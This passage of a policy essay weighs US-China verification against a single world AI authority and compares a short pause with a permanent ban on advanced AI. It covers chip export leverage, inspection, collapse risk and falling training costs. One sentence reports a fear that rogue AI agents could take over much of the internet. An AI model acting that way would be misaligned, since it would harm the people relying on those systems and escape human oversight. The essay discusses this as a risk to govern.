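The case against a single authority is that the American and Chinese governments currently control most of what matters for AI. American companies and factories in allied countries dominate the supply of advanced chips, and Bessent thinks China's own chipmakers are many years behind. If both governments saw uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, each would have a reason to limit its companies whatever the other did. Each would mainly need assurance that the other was doing the same. Inspectors at the largest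 data centres could provide much of that assurance without the power to command either government.

Both countries can also punish a breach without going to war. The United States can restrict chip exports, and China showed in 2025 that it could hurt American industry by restricting exports of rare-earth metals. Either could also resume AI development, as long as it had kept its laboratories ready. Agreeing on a constitution for a world authority would take years, but Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

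This argument depends on what governments believe. Washington and Beijing want advanced AI far more than Washington and Moscow wanted to keep their chemical weapons. If Washington or Beijing thinks it can win the race and control the result, inspections alone won't make it stop. I find the case against a single authority more persuasive for the next few years, when a breakout needs large numbers of chips and a rival might still catch up. That could change if dangerous models become cheap to build, or if a few weeks' lead becomes enough to win.

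### A pause and a permanent ban

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The Institute's draft would stay in force until people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Nobody knows when that would be, so it might have to work for decades.

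The longer a limit must last, the more likely it is to fail. An agreement with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 6 per cent chance of collapsing within three years and a 64 per cent chance within fifty. The risk also grows as training gets cheaper. If training costs fell by a factor of three each year, a $1 billion model would cost about $37 million after three years and $17,000 after ten. A ban would slow that fall by restricting research, but it would have to keep doing so in every country, under future governments as well as current ones.

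A permanent ban is also harder to negotiate than a short pause. A pause would keep the United States ahead only briefly, and China might accept this in return for a lower risk of disaster. A permanent ban that left existing models in use could preserve the American lead for good, so each side would fight harder over the terms, as Fearon's model predicts. More intrusive inspections would also give people more reason to fear what Thiel warns of, a body that uses the danger to justify permanent power.

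Unlike a permanent ban, a short pause becomes harder to enforce near its end if both sides know the date. Neither can deter cheating in the last months by threatening to end the pause, because it is about to end anyway. Each then has a reason to resume the restricted work early, and even earlier if it expects the other to do so. The parties could avoid this by making the end depend on safety tests instead of a date, or by lifting the limits gradually so that an early start gained little.

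During a pause, companies would keep their chips and staff, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly, and so could a country that had kept it and needed to respond. A permanent ban could make breakout much slower by destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. But the Institute's draft would let people keep using existing AI services such as ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to watch the remaining chips for as long as the ban lasted.
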